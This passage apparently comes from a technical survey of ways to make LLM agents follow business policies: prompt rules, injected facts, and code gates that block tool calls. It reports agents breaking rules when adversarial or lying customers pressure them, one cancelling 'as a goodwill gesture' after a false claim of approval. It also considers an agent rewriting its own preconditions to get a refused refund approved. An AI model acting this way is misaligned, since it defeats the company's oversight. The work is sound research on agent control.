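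| Laule and colleagues | Everything, including preconditions | The resulting plan works | 89.6% |

The second and third rows come from Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, who ran about 60 tasks per setting and allowed up to three attempts. The low figures for numbers and times are hard to interpret, because exact matching also rejects files that describe the task correctly in a different way. They still justify caution, since refund rules consist largely of amounts and deadlines. Small models are weaker. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, found that a planner could solve only 10% to 38% of the readable files from four open models before any extra training.

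Most of these studies don't test whether a model can supply the preconditions, which a gate needs. In all but the last row, the researchers supplied the actions and their preconditions, and the model filled in the starting state, the goal or both. A gate gets the starting state from the database.

*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Its system wrote the preconditions and effects from a plain description and the names of the actions. Its plans worked in 89.6% of 106 problems, compared with at most 45.3% for earlier methods of this kind. But a working plan is weak evidence about the preconditions. If they omit the rule that a booking must be cancelled before a refund, the planner may still happen to choose the right order, and the test will pass. A gate using those preconditions would allow the refund first whenever an agent proposed it.

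Petruzzellis and colleagues have experts write the preconditions of basic actions and a model write those of larger steps, such as "pour wine into the cup", because there are too many possible steps to list. When the checker finds an error in a plan, the model revises the conditions. This helps when a robot planner's first guess at a condition was wrong. If a gate on tool calls worked this way, an agent could get a refused refund approved by rewriting the rule, so a company should set its preconditions before the agent starts work and not let the agent change them.

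## Choosing between a rule in the prompt and a rule in code

A gate that tests preconditions is one way to get an agent to follow a rule, but most builders start by writing the rule into the prompt, the instructions the model reads before it replies. That takes a minute and needs no access to the records, but the model may overlook or misapply the rule. Two intermediate options are to have a program look up the facts and pass them to the model, or to have it work out what the facts imply and tell the model what to do.

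| Method | What the software does in the refund example |
|---|---|
| Tell | Puts "no refunds after departure" in the prompt |
| Show | Adds "K7Q2MD: departed 09:10 today" to the conversation |
| Instruct | Adds "This booking is not refundable. Do not issue a refund." |
| Refuse | Blocks the call to `issue_refund` and returns an error |

One product can combine several of these. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* describes a coding agent that loads some instructions in every session and others only when they are relevant to the files it is working on. It also supports hooks, which are commands that the software runs at fixed points regardless of what the model decides. Anthropic recommends hooks for enforcing a project's rules.

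### How far a prompt gets

*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls a rule in a prompt a "Pretty Please" request, which is useful as guidance but doesn't guarantee that the model will comply. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how often Claude Sonnet 5 follows such rules. Another model wrote requests meant to make the agent break a rule, such as a limit on transfers. Without the policy in its prompt, Claude Sonnet 5 made a forbidden call in over 98% of these conversations, mostly because the test used requests that had already led an agent without the policy to break it. With the policy in the prompt, the rate was 13% to 15%, and the model refused about 9% of legitimate requests. Ordinary customers would probably cause fewer violations, since they aren't trying to cause them.

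A rule in the prompt works less well if the model lacks the facts to apply it. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), agents broke a rule in 95.3% of 300 risky runs. Adding the rules to the prompt, but not the facts about the people and records involved, reduced the rate to 40.7%.

### Comparing the four levels

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) compares all four methods on the same tasks. The agent carries out a purchasing project for a user, with steps such as selecting a vendor and placing the order. The user asks for steps out of order, changes the plan midway and sometimes mentions finished work without wanting it repeated.

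A program outside the prompt keeps track of the project as a task-state machine, G = (V, E, σ, α):

- V is the set of steps.
- E is the set of pairs (u, v) in which step v requires step u.
- σ gives each step a status: to do, blocked, done or cancelled.
- α is the set of finished steps that the user has explicitly asked to repeat.

The program marks a step as done only when it has a receipt from a valid execution, so the agent can't change a step's status by claiming to have finished it. The program marks a step as blocked if any prerequisite is unfinished. If the user requests a step that is marked to do or is in α, the agent should execute it exactly once. Otherwise it should execute nothing.

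The agent's own model extracts the steps and prerequisites from the user's description of the project. At every turn, a separate call to that model, known as the matcher, identifies which step the user means.

In one conversation, the agent had already obtained an insurance certificate when the user mentioned the delivery insurance again. The agent should have confirmed that the work was done. Given only the transcript, Qwen3-235B repeated the step. Given a checklist that marked the step as done, it acknowledged the mark but still repeated the step. When the program sent it a message that the step was already done, it confirmed this and did nothing more.

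Zhang and colleagues count a conversation as a success only if the agent handled every one of its 44 turns correctly. These are the success rates for projects with ten steps, with 128 conversations per cell:

| What the agent gets | 235B model | 235B model with reasoning | 35B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Exact checklist | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Instruction at each turn | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
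| Instruction and a gate | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The agent had the rules in its prompt in every row of the table, so the results show what each method adds to a prompt. With the transcript alone, the 235B model's success more than doubled when it could reason before each reply. The gate then added little, and the difference between instructions and the gate was no longer statistically significant.

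The gaps in the first column are partly due to the scoring, which counted a step's code as an execution even if the agent quoted it while refusing. Ignoring these quotations changes the four rates to 0.50, 0.79, 0.90 and 0.98, which makes the checklist look much better and shrinks the gate's lead over instructions. We also learn little about the agent from the gate's score, because a program with no memory that executed every request would score 0.99 behind the same gate.

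### What limits each level

A checklist helps only if the model acts on it. The 235B model did better with a status list it wrote itself (0.70) than with the exact list (0.55), although nobody checked the entries it wrote. A model may be more likely to act on a status it has written than on one it has only read.

A rule in the prompt works only if the model follows it. When the program told the agent not to execute a step, the 35B model complied 85% of the time, the 235B model 95%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model, every time. The rule's placement also matters. Moving the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions at the start, cut the 235B model's success from 0.84 to 0.39.

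An instruction's content matters as well as its timing. In *FIRE*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) gave a coding agent short instructions at moments that had preceded earlier failures. For example, if the agent had started a server that would stop when its session ended, it was told to restart the server separately before finishing. On 14 tasks that had such instructions, the agent succeeded in 61% of attempts, compared with 39% without them and 36% with a generic request, sent at the same moments, to review its work. The sample is small (the 25-point difference between specific and generic instructions has p = 0.061), and the specific instructions came from failures on the same benchmark, so they might help less on new tasks.

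A gate depends on the accuracy of its facts. When Zhang and colleagues deliberately corrupted the program's record, success fell from 0.98 to 0.72 with about 0.8 errors per conversation, and to 0.06 with 6.5 errors. A gate also can't make an agent take a step that the agent has skipped.

The matcher is another weak point. It was almost perfect on the standard requests, but when another model reworded them, it identified the right step about 97.6% of the time, which is about one mistake per 44-turn conversation. Success fell from 0.92 to 0.58 with instructions and from 1.00 to 0.78 with the gate, but did not fall with the transcript or the checklist. A wrong instruction misleads a model that follows it, even though the model would have understood the request by itself.

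### One outside test where the gate helped and one where it hurt

Zhang and colleagues then had the 235B model turn the airline policy of τ²-bench into 16 rules, and tried four versions of the agent, all with the policy in the prompt:

| Version | Task success | Rule-breaking writes that ran |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.39 | 26 |
| Relevant facts shown after each lookup | 0.52 | 4 |
| Warning, but the agent may repeat the call | 0.49 | 8 |
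| Gate | 0.54 | 0 |

The three versions with added checks had similar success rates, and the differences could be due to chance, so much of the gain probably comes from giving the model the right information at the right moment. The three versions differed more clearly in how many forbidden calls ran.

PolicyGuide, by Kang and colleagues, also stops the first unauthorised write after a customer's message, gives guidance and then permits a retry. The retry allows for exceptions, but it also means a customer can persuade the agent to break a rule. In the airline test, the agent repeated nine of the calls it had been warned about, and eight still broke the rules. In one case, the customer said that a colleague had approved a cancellation, and the agent went ahead "as a goodwill gesture".

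The same gate made almost no difference to a newer 35B model, which scored 0.730 without it and 0.755 with it. That model attempted a call the gate could catch in only 3.5% of its runs, compared with 24% for the 235B model. The 35B model's mistakes were mostly wrong details in permitted calls, such as the wrong flight. The gate still stopped its forbidden writes, but there were too few to affect the average.

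On PM-Bench, the gate did harm. This benchmark simulates a week in which an agent must carry out tasks when their cues appear, for example in a short description of what is happening. The main difficulty is noticing the cue, which requires interpreting text. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the agent misses tasks or picks the wrong ones:

| What the agent gets | 235B model | 35B model |
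|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Checklist | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Instruction at each turn | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Gate that enforces the matcher's judgement | 0.70 | 0.55 |

The 35B model's matcher recognised only 37% of the due tasks. The gate refused 21.5 choices per run on average, and 16.8 of those choices were correct. A gate that refused only tasks the record listed as finished or cancelled scored 0.66, slightly above the transcript alone.

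### Four gates on the airline tasks

Reddy and colleagues wrote four gates by hand and put them in front of the airline's permissive tools. Without the gates, 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures with these tools had raised no error message. The gates check that a reservation is eligible for cancellation, that baggage charges are correct, that the number of passengers stays the same, and that the agent has read each record before changing it. Each gate only reads the database, and returns a reason when it refuses a call.

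Success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% across 250 runs with each version, a gain of 12.4 points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2). In a repeat with new random seeds and three times as many runs, success rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, with pass^5 rising from 8.0% to 26.0%.

Most of the gain came from tasks where a gate refused something. On those 26 tasks, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be due to chance. One would expect this pattern if the gates caused the improvement.

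A stronger model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%. The interval for that gain is 0.4 to 20.8 points, and nobody has replicated it. In 43 of 250 runs, GPT-5.2 still attempted calls that the gates refused.

Reddy and colleagues also compared each refusal with the reference solution, including those of a fifth gate, for basic economy tickets, that they left out of the main set:

| Gate | Refusals | False blocks | Precision | Change in success without this gate |
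|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 0 | 100% | −2 points |
| Read before write | 90 | 20 | 78% | +3 points |
| Baggage | 42 | 40 | 5% | +3 points |
| Basic economy | 18 | 3 | 83% | +6 points |
| Passenger count | 9 | 0 | 100% | +4 points |

Precision is the share of refusals that were right. The baggage gate's refusals were almost always wrong, although its rule sounds simple. Some of the read-before-write gate's false blocks may be near misses, which this comparison counts as legitimate calls. In the last column, only the cancellation gate helped the average. The small differences in that column are probably noisy, but a correct refusal raises success only if the agent then finds a permitted alternative.

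The cancellation gate was particularly useful when a customer gave false information to get a forbidden cancellation. On the clearest such task, agents with the gates succeeded in all 16 runs, while the versions without them succeeded at most once in 16. If the model knew the rule but believed the customer, repeating the rule in the prompt wouldn't have helped, though showing the model the booking record might have.

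The result has three weaknesses. Reddy and colleagues evaluated their gates on the same tasks they used to develop them, and they didn't test a more forceful prompt. Each refusal also explains the rule, so part of the gain may come from the explanation rather than the block.

### Where gates add nothing

Retail tools in τ²-bench already refuse many forbidden calls. Reddy and colleagues added gates to the retail domain as a control, and success on eight tasks fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. They attribute most of the drop to a bug that blocked corrected calls the tool would have accepted. This fits LeanGuard's results, where nearly all of the drop in success came from retail.

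They also tried a gate on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a test of whether models call functions correctly. The gate checked only that the function existed, and it refused no calls in 200 tasks. Success was 52.5% without it and 51.0% with it. Most bad calls on that test return an error, so the agent finds out about them without a gate.

From these comparisons, Reddy and colleagues draw five conditions that a benchmark must meet for gates like theirs to show a benefit:

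1. The agent acts through structured tool calls.
2. The tools are permissive.
3. A program can decide the rule from the call and the current state.
4. The evaluation checks the final state, so that it detects silent failures.
5. The tasks lead agents to break the rule.

The fourth condition is about measurement. A gate can protect a live service without such an evaluation, but the company won't see the benefit in its success rate. Because of the fifth condition, results on selected tasks are misleading. On eight airline tasks with many violations, the gates raised success by 30.0 points, more than twice the gain on all 50 tasks.

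### When stricter rules stop the work

Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, found a much worse trade-off. They replayed scripted sequences of calls, such as file edits and web requests, and altered 20% of the eligible calls to make them unsafe or invalid. They also simulated faults such as timeouts. Five sets of rules, or policy packs, ranged from no checks to strict ones, with 45 runs each:

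| Policy pack | Unsafe calls stopped | Legitimate calls blocked | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 0% | 0.356 |
| Schema check | 0% | 0% | 0.356 |
| List of allowed tools | 0% | 0% | 0.356 |
| Limits on arguments, calls and retries | 59.7% | 6.7% | 0.133 |
| Human approval and removal of secrets | 68.1% | 6.7% | 0.067 |

Each pack includes the checks in the rows above it. Only 3 of 45 runs succeeded with the strictest pack, compared with 16 with no checks. The drop from 6 successes to 3 between the last two packs could easily be due to chance, and so could the extra unsafe calls that the strictest pack stopped.

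These results probably overstate how much gates would hurt an AI agent's performance, because the tests used a script instead of a language model, and a script can't read a refusal and try something else. The limits on retries may also have ended runs that would have recovered from a simulated fault. When Hong and colleagues gave gates to real models, task success on the airline tasks rose from 0.36 to 0.48 for GPT-4o and from 0.68 to 0.70 for GPT-5, although neither gain was statistically significant. For GPT-5 as an in-car assistant, it rose from 0.59 to 0.72, which was significant. The researchers suggest that the error message lets the model correct mistakes that would otherwise have led to the wrong result.

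Still, the replay shows what happens when the caller can't adapt. A weak model that keeps repeating a refused call is much like the script.

### The case for prompts

Some rules need judgement, which makes them hard to enforce in code. Hong and colleagues found that code could enforce 74% of the requirements in three benchmark policies, one of which a language model had written for the study. The rest were mostly about style, unsupported statements, the order of a conversation, and common sense. A program can require an identity check before a refund, because both are tool calls, but it can't easily tell whether the agent asked for the customer's details before discussing the trip.

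Many instructions are also too vague for code. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 safety benchmarks for agents, and 19 of them gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. A model can make a reasonable attempt at following such an instruction, but a programmer would first have to decide what it means, which may be worth doing anyway.

Prompts also handle exceptions better. The airline policy forbids changing a trip's origin or destination. An early version of Zhang and colleagues' rules therefore treated a switch from New York's JFK airport to LaGuardia as a violation, even though the benchmark's own solutions include that switch. A model may well infer that both airports serve the same city, but the gate blocked the change until the researchers revised the rule.

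Finally, models are getting better at following written rules. In tests by Hong and colleagues, GPT-4o broke an enforceable rule in 52% of airline runs and GPT-5 in 20%. The researchers could not classify another 10% of GPT-5's runs. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), agents on customer-management tasks obeyed every prohibition in 91.2% of the 2,640 trials that included any, and most failures on those tasks came from unfinished work. *AgentLTL* (2026) reports that blocking calls with a warning improved compliance for five of seven models, mainly the weakest, while two strong models got slightly worse.

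The case for relying on a prompt rule alone is weaker when a single violation is expensive. A failure rate of 8.8% is far too high for payments, even if it used to be worse. Developers can also use both methods, with a prompt to help the agent get the call right the first time and a gate in code to stop the calls it gets wrong.

### A decision procedure

For each rule, a builder can work through these questions:

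```
choose_method(rule):
    if applying the rule takes judgement:
        return PROMPT, with a critic if mistakes are expensive
    if the tool already refuses calls that break the rule:
        return PROMPT
    run the gate without blocking, and log what it would refuse
    if harm prevented > cost of false blocks:
        return PROMPT + GATE
    return PROMPT + the relevant facts or an instruction
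```

If the builder controls the tool, the check belongs inside it. The rule also belongs in the prompt in every case, because adding it there takes little effort and avoids needless refusals.

The comparison of harm and cost can use a simple formula. Let v be the share of proposed calls that break the rule, r the share of those that the gate catches, and f the share of legitimate calls that it wrongly blocks. Let H be the harm from one forbidden call and B the cost of one false block. The gate is worth using if

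v × r × H > (1 − v) × f × B

If P is the gate's precision, P / (1 − P) equals v × r divided by (1 − v) × f. The condition then becomes

H / B > (1 − P) / P

The baggage gate made 40 false blocks and 2 correct ones, so it is worth using only if a wrong baggage change is more than 20 times as harmful as a false block. For the read-before-write gate, the threshold is only 20/70, or about 0.3. The cancellation gate had no false blocks, so it is worth using if any violations occur and it isn't too much work to maintain. Writing the gate also takes work, although *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) compiles gates from a written policy automatically.

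The formula also shows how better models change the answer. Suppose a gate catches every violation and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate calls:

| Share of calls that break the rule | Precision | Harm needed, relative to a false block |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | more than 0.09 times |
| 1% | 50% | more than 1 time |
| 0.1% | 9% | more than 10 times |

A gate that was clearly useful with an old model can become a nuisance with a new one. A company should therefore repeat the logging step whenever it changes the model. A gate without false blocks doesn't have this problem, which favours simple rules based on exact data.

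Zhang and colleagues used logging to decide whether to test a gate on another model. They replayed the model's calls through their rules and planned to run the gated version only if at least 15% of runs contained a call the gate would catch. Just 3% did, so they skipped the test. This is a sensible way to limit the number of experiments, but a company shouldn't copy the threshold, because a rare mistake may still be expensive.

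Applied to the help-desk policies, the procedure gives these answers:

| Rule | Deciding fact | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel a retail order only while it is pending | The tool already refuses | Prompt |
| Don't cancel an ineligible airline ticket | Permissive tool, frequent violations, no false blocks in the audit | Prompt and gate |
| Charge for bags by cabin and membership | The tested gate was wrong 95% of the time | Prompt and the customer's allowance, until someone fixes the gate |
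| Offer compensation only if the customer asks | Takes judgement | Prompt and perhaps a critic |

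## Turning a written policy into executable rules

Reddy and colleagues wrote their four airline gates by hand. A company with a long policy needs many more rules than that, and has to revise some of them whenever the policy changes. Several research groups therefore have a language model draft the rules from the policy document before the agent starts work. The job has five steps, whether a person or a model does it:

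1. Split the policy into clauses that each state one requirement.
2. Attach each clause to the tools it governs.
3. Write a rule that a program can evaluate.
4. Test the rule on calls it should allow and calls it should refuse.
5. Load the rule into the gate, together with the clause it came from.

Take the clause on cancellations in the airline policy of τ²-bench. It governs one tool, and as a rule it looks like this:

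```
refuse cancel_reservation unless
    hours_since_booking <= 24
    or airline_cancelled_flight
    or cabin == "business"
    or (insured and reason_is_covered)
```

Even this clause takes some interpretation. The policy lists when the agent may cancel, and the rule assumes that the agent may not cancel otherwise. Four of the five facts are in the company's records, but only the customer can supply the reason.

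### ToolGuard: Python guards with generated tests

ToolGuard, which Zwerdling and colleagues at IBM presented at the EMNLP 2025 conference, was probably the first system to automate the whole sequence. At build time, a model first reads the policy and the tool descriptions and lists the clauses that apply to each tool, with supporting passages. Further prompts tell it to look for clauses it missed, split compound clauses and merge duplicates. The model then reviews whether a guard would have the information to check each clause, and archives any that fail this review, with an explanation. For the remaining clauses, it writes examples of compliant and non-compliant requests.

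A domain expert can edit the result in an interface that shows which parts of the document are not yet attached to any tool.

To produce the code, an ordinary program first generates a skeleton of data types, tool signatures and empty guard functions, which came to over 800 lines for the airline. A model then turns each example into a test, inventing the tool responses it needs, such as a flight with two seats left for a party of three. Next, the model writes one Python function per clause and revises it until it passes a type checker and all its tests, or until the model runs out of attempts. When the agent proposes a call, the tool's guard runs all the functions for that tool and stops the call if any of them fails.

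Zwerdling and colleagues tested the two steps separately. They mapped the policy to the airline's 14 tools by hand and compared the models' mappings with their own. GPT-4o found 77% of the relevant passages, and 88% of the passages it chose were right. Claude Sonnet 3.5 found only 57%. Missing passages matter more than wrong ones, because a reviewer can easily delete a wrong passage but may not notice a missing one. Adding irrelevant policies to the document lowered GPT-4o's combined score from 0.80 to 0.65–0.73, so a long company manual would probably cause more errors than this short policy.

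To test the code, they wrote 61 tests by hand for the six write tools. Guards written by GPT-4.1 passed 82% of these on average with the handmade mapping and 75% with GPT-4o's. Guards written by GPT-4o passed only 31%. The guards failed more often on legitimate calls than on violations, mainly because bugs kept them from finishing. A guard that blocks a call by crashing would pass the violation tests for the wrong reason.

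The final test used live agents on 22 of the 50 original τ-bench airline tasks, with ten attempts at each:

| | pass^1 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt | 45.0% | 22.7% |
| Generated guards | 68.5% | 50.0% |

Showing the agent the policy again before each action raised pass^10 only to 27.3%, so a reminder doesn't explain the guards' whole gain. But in all 22 tasks the customer asks for something the policy forbids. The other 28 tasks would have shown how often the guards block legitimate requests, which was the more common error in the hand-written tests.

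### NOMOS: rules from a closed vocabulary

NOMOS, by Yu and colleagues, doesn't let the model write code. A person first prepares a list of named conditions, each with a function that evaluates it, and the model can only choose from this list. There are 34 conditions for the three τ²-bench domains. Here is one of the resulting airline rules:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Identifier | AIR-AUTO-FBD-06 |
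| Type | Forbidden |
| Condition | `passenger_count_changed` |
| Tools | `update_reservation_passengers` |
| Clause | "The user can modify passengers but cannot modify the number of passengers." |

A "forbidden" rule blocks a call while its condition holds, and a "precondition" rule blocks a call until its condition holds. If a fact the rule depends on is missing, a precondition blocks the call but a forbidden rule lets it through, so the compiler prefers preconditions for consent and authorisation.

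Compilation has four passes, and only the second uses a model:

1. A program splits the policy into clauses.
2. Gemma 4 26B, a small open-weight model, proposes rules for each clause by completing the phrase "block when". A program works out the type of each rule from the condition, because the model had sometimes blocked the permitted case when it could write rules freely. The model goes through the policy five times, since its output varies between runs, and each rule needs a majority of the five samples.
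3. A program checks every proposed rule and repairs or rejects the faulty ones.
4. A program saves the surviving rules, with a log of every repair and rejection.

The checks in the third pass need only the tool schemas and two tables that a person writes along with the vocabulary. One table lists the tools that can satisfy each condition, and the other lists the arguments that each condition reads.

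The most instructive fault comes from the retail policy, which requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation by looking up their user ID, either by email or by name and zip code. The model proposed a rule that blocked all tools until the customer was authenticated. This is how a conversation would have gone:

| Step | Call | Authenticated? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
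| 1 | `get_order_details` | No | Blocked |
| 2 | `find_user_id_by_email` | No | Blocked |
| 3 | `find_user_id_by_name_zip` | No | Blocked |

Only the last two tools can authenticate a customer, and the rule blocks both, so the condition could never become true and the agent could never do anything. The check finds this by comparing the tools that can satisfy the condition with the tools the rule blocks. The program then unblocks any tool that is in both sets. The repaired rule still requires authentication for ten other tools, but it no longer causes a deadlock.

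The log shows what happened to every proposed rule:

| Outcome | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed in five samples | 79 | 53 |
| Repaired: blocked the tools that satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| Repaired: demanded confirmation for read calls | 5 | 0 |
| Condition reads an argument the tool lacks | 8 | 1 |
| Rejected: no tool can satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| Rejected: covers all tools and can't be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
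| Rejected: no majority | 3 | 1 |
| Merged as duplicates | 42 | 45 |
| Enforced | 10 | 5 |

The repaired rules went on to the vote, so a rule can be counted in more than one row. The argument check rejected all eight of its airline cases and repaired its one retail case. In total, 37% of the airline proposals and 13% of the retail proposals had a structural defect, meaning they named real tools but could not work properly.

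When Yu and colleagues reran the extraction without the checks, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not function. Larger models still need checking. Of a frontier model's 91 airline proposals, six read a missing argument, and one of its finished rules would have blocked all 14 tools because it required authentication in a domain that has no tool for it.

The compiled rules did about as well as rules from other sources. With the same small model as the agent, success on the airline tasks was 39.2% without a gate, 47.6% with the ten compiled rules, 42.8% with 16 hand-written rules and 46.4% with the frontier model's rules. Most of these differences could be due to chance. The gate also greatly reduced rule-breaking writes. Yu and colleagues have published the rules but not the compiler.

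The checks look at one rule at a time, so two rules can still deadlock each other. If a lookup requires a login and the login requires that lookup, each rule passes alone but neither tool can ever run. A builder can catch this with a short search over the whole set:

```
usable = tools with no preconditions
repeat until nothing changes:
    add each tool whose every precondition can be met
        by the customer or by a tool in usable
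report every tool that was never added
```

### Replaying recorded conversations

A rule can pass every structural check and still be wrong. The telecom policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. An early version of NOMOS compiled this into a rule that forbade payment requests while the customer had an overdue bill, which is the only time an agent should send one.

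Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying the rules over recorded conversations in which the agent had worked without a gate. For each tool, they counted how many calls in the successful runs the rules would have refused. The faulty rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same rule also guarded the tool that resumes a suspended line, where it was correct and would have refused none of 44 calls. The repair is therefore to remove the rule from the payment request tool and keep it on the resume tool.

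The replay takes almost no time and needs no model, but it has clear limits:

- It flags a rule only if the rule refuses at least 90% of a tool's calls, so a rule that wrongly refuses half of them passes.
- It can't judge a rule for a tool that no successful run used. This was the case for the airline's compensation certificates.
- A successful run may contain calls that broke the policy without changing the score, so some refusals in the replay are correct.

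The first limit matters most. None of the airline or retail rules reached 90%, although at least one was wrong. A builder with a few hours to spare should read a sample of the refused calls for every rule, not only for those that reach 90%. The method also needs recordings, which a company can collect by running the gate without blocking calls.

### Solvers, Datalog and contracts

Other systems use formal methods, which prove something about a rule where a test only tries examples.

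An SMT solver is a program that takes a set of logical formulas, often with arithmetic, and either finds values that make them all true or shows that there are none. *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) applies one to tool calls. According to Yu and colleagues, a language model helps translate the policy into constraints under human guidance, and the solver then checks every call against them. The check shows that a call satisfies the constraints, but ordinary code can show this too when all the facts are known.

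A solver is probably more useful for comparing two versions of a rule before deployment. Suppose one version allows cancellation up to 24 hours after booking, and another allows it up to one calendar day after. A builder can use the solver to find a case where the two versions give different results, such as a ticket bought at 00:30 on 3 March and cancelled at 23:00 on 4 March, one calendar day but 46.5 hours later. Someone who knows the policy can decide in seconds whether to allow that cancellation, without reading either rule.

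*MANTRA* (2026) automates this kind of search to validate test material for agents. It encodes a domain twice, as a model of how the domain works and as a set of compliance checks, and uses the Z3 solver to search for a sequence of calls on which the two conflict. The search only covers sequences up to a fixed length, so it can miss conflicts that appear only in longer ones.

**Datalog.** Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present FORGE, the current version of PCAS, the monitor that searched messages for keywords. Its rules are in Datalog, a language for database queries. This one, slightly shortened, stops an agent from adding bags that the customer didn't ask for:

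```
Deny(a) :-
    is_tool(a, "book_reservation"),
    tool_arg(a, "total_baggages") > 0,
    not UserRequestedBags().
```

The symbol `:-` means "if" and the commas mean "and". Datalog is limited enough that every evaluation ends and gives exactly one answer for a given set of facts. Rules can refer to themselves, which lets them follow a chain of events of any length. For example, FORGE can require an agent's database query to depend on an approval its supervisor gave in the same session. In a multi-agent system that consults official drug labels, FORGE prevented all unapproved queries. Without it, the agents made 40 in 15 trials.

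FORGE guarantees that a call the policy denies will never run, under the same conditions as LeanGuard: complete coverage and accurate facts. Here are its results on τ²-bench, without and with enforcement:

| Agent | Airline pass^1 | Airline pass^4 | Retail pass^1 | Retail pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5 → 86.0% | 64.0 → 72.0% | 88.4 → 89.0% | 77.2 → 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0 → 77.5% | 34.0 → 62.0% | 82.9 → 86.0% | 64.0 → 67.5% |
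| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5 → 81.0% | 76.0 → 68.0% | 87.5 → 87.3% | 74.6 → 77.2% |

FORGE blocked at least one call in 33 of the 150 combinations of agent and airline task (three agents, 50 tasks). The success rate in those 33 rose by 31.1 points, which accounts for the entire average gain of 6.8 points across all 150. The retail gain was only 1.1 points, which fits the earlier finding that gates add little when the tools already refuse many forbidden calls. The average airline conversation took 70.7 seconds with FORGE and 67.1 without it.

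**Contracts.** *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) applies Hoare contracts to guards in a system built at Google. A model writes a guard in Python and a contract for it, and asks the user about anything ambiguous in the request. If no user is available, it picks the most plausible reading. The system then runs generated tests on the guard. Finally, a program called Nagini tries to prove that the guard meets its contract for every possible input.

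Suppose a model writes this guard for cancellations:

```
def may_cancel(hours, airline_cancelled, business,
               insured, reason_covered):
    return (hours <= 24 or airline_cancelled
            or business or insured)
```

A model might write a cancellation rule that checks whether a customer has insurance but not whether the insurance covers the reason for cancelling. Tests might miss this if every insured customer in them has a covered reason. If the contract requires both insurance and a covered reason, an attempt to prove that the rule meets the contract can't succeed. The failed attempt can give the model a counterexample to work from, such as an insured economy passenger who cancels after 30 hours because of a change of plans.

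In VeriGuard, a language model still fills in the guard's arguments at run time. If the model wrongly sets `reason_covered` to true, even a correct guard will allow a cancellation it should block.

This is how the approaches compare:

| System | What the machinery establishes | Work before deployment | Work for each call |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolGuard | The code passes generated tests | A model writes the tests and code | Ordinary code and lookups |
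| NOMOS | Each rule is able to function | A person writes the vocabulary; 40 model calls for the airline | Ordinary code, in microseconds |
| Winston, Winston and Just | The call satisfies the constraints | A person guides the translation | A solver run |
| FORGE | A denied call never runs | Translation and review | Under a millisecond |
| VeriGuard | The code meets its contract | Tests and a proof for each guard | A model call to fill in the arguments |

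For most help-desk rules, the structural checks in NOMOS seem the best choice, since they take little effort and catch faults that would stop the agent from working at all. A proof makes more sense for a rule with many interacting conditions, such as a refund formula. Datalog suits rules about chains of approvals.

### What a proof leaves open

None of these shows that a rule matches the policy, and neither does LeanGuard's proof. If a model misreads the insurance clause and leaves the reason out of both the guard and the contract, the proof still succeeds and the airline refunds people it shouldn't.

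VeriGuard is particularly vulnerable to this. Its models write the guard and the contract from the same request, and from the second round on, the model revising the contract also sees the previous guard. When a proof fails, the system can change either the guard or the contract, so the contract may gradually come to match the code it is supposed to test. *interwhen* (2026) has a similar weakness. A frontier model writes a formal specification from the policy, then writes a checker in Lean and a proof that the checker agrees with the specification.

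Translating a written policy into rules sometimes introduces errors. *Soteria* (2026), which verifies agents' plans against formal rules, needed only a few hours of work for each benchmark policy, mostly to read the policy and check generated output. When the researchers audited their results, they still found wrong and missing rules.

One faulty NOMOS rule survived several checks. The airline policy bars customers from modifying basic economy flights, and the compiler attached this restriction to the tool that changes flights. But the same tool also changes the cabin, and another clause lets basic economy customers upgrade as long as they keep their flights. In a sample of refusals that Yu and colleagues audited, the rule had refused 15 calls, all of which changed only the cabin. At least four were legitimate. The rule had passed the structural checks, the majority vote and the replay. Comparing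 it with the hand-written rules didn't expose the error either, because they contained the same mistake.

Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking the rules against the policy in both directions. Coverage means every requirement in the policy has a rule, and faithfulness means the policy justifies every rule. Both checks rely on judgement, and coverage seems to be the weaker of the two. NOMOS proposed rules for only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. Its compiled rules would have refused 228 of the 234 airline calls that the hand-written rules refuse, but only 153 of the 190 retail calls.

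A reviewer checking whether a rule is faithful to the policy needs the right clause, and the clause recorded with the rule can be misleading. For example, NOMOS has a correct rule that an agent can cancel only pending orders, but it cites a sentence that allows action on "pending or delivered orders". A reviewer who compared the two would conclude that the rule was too strict.

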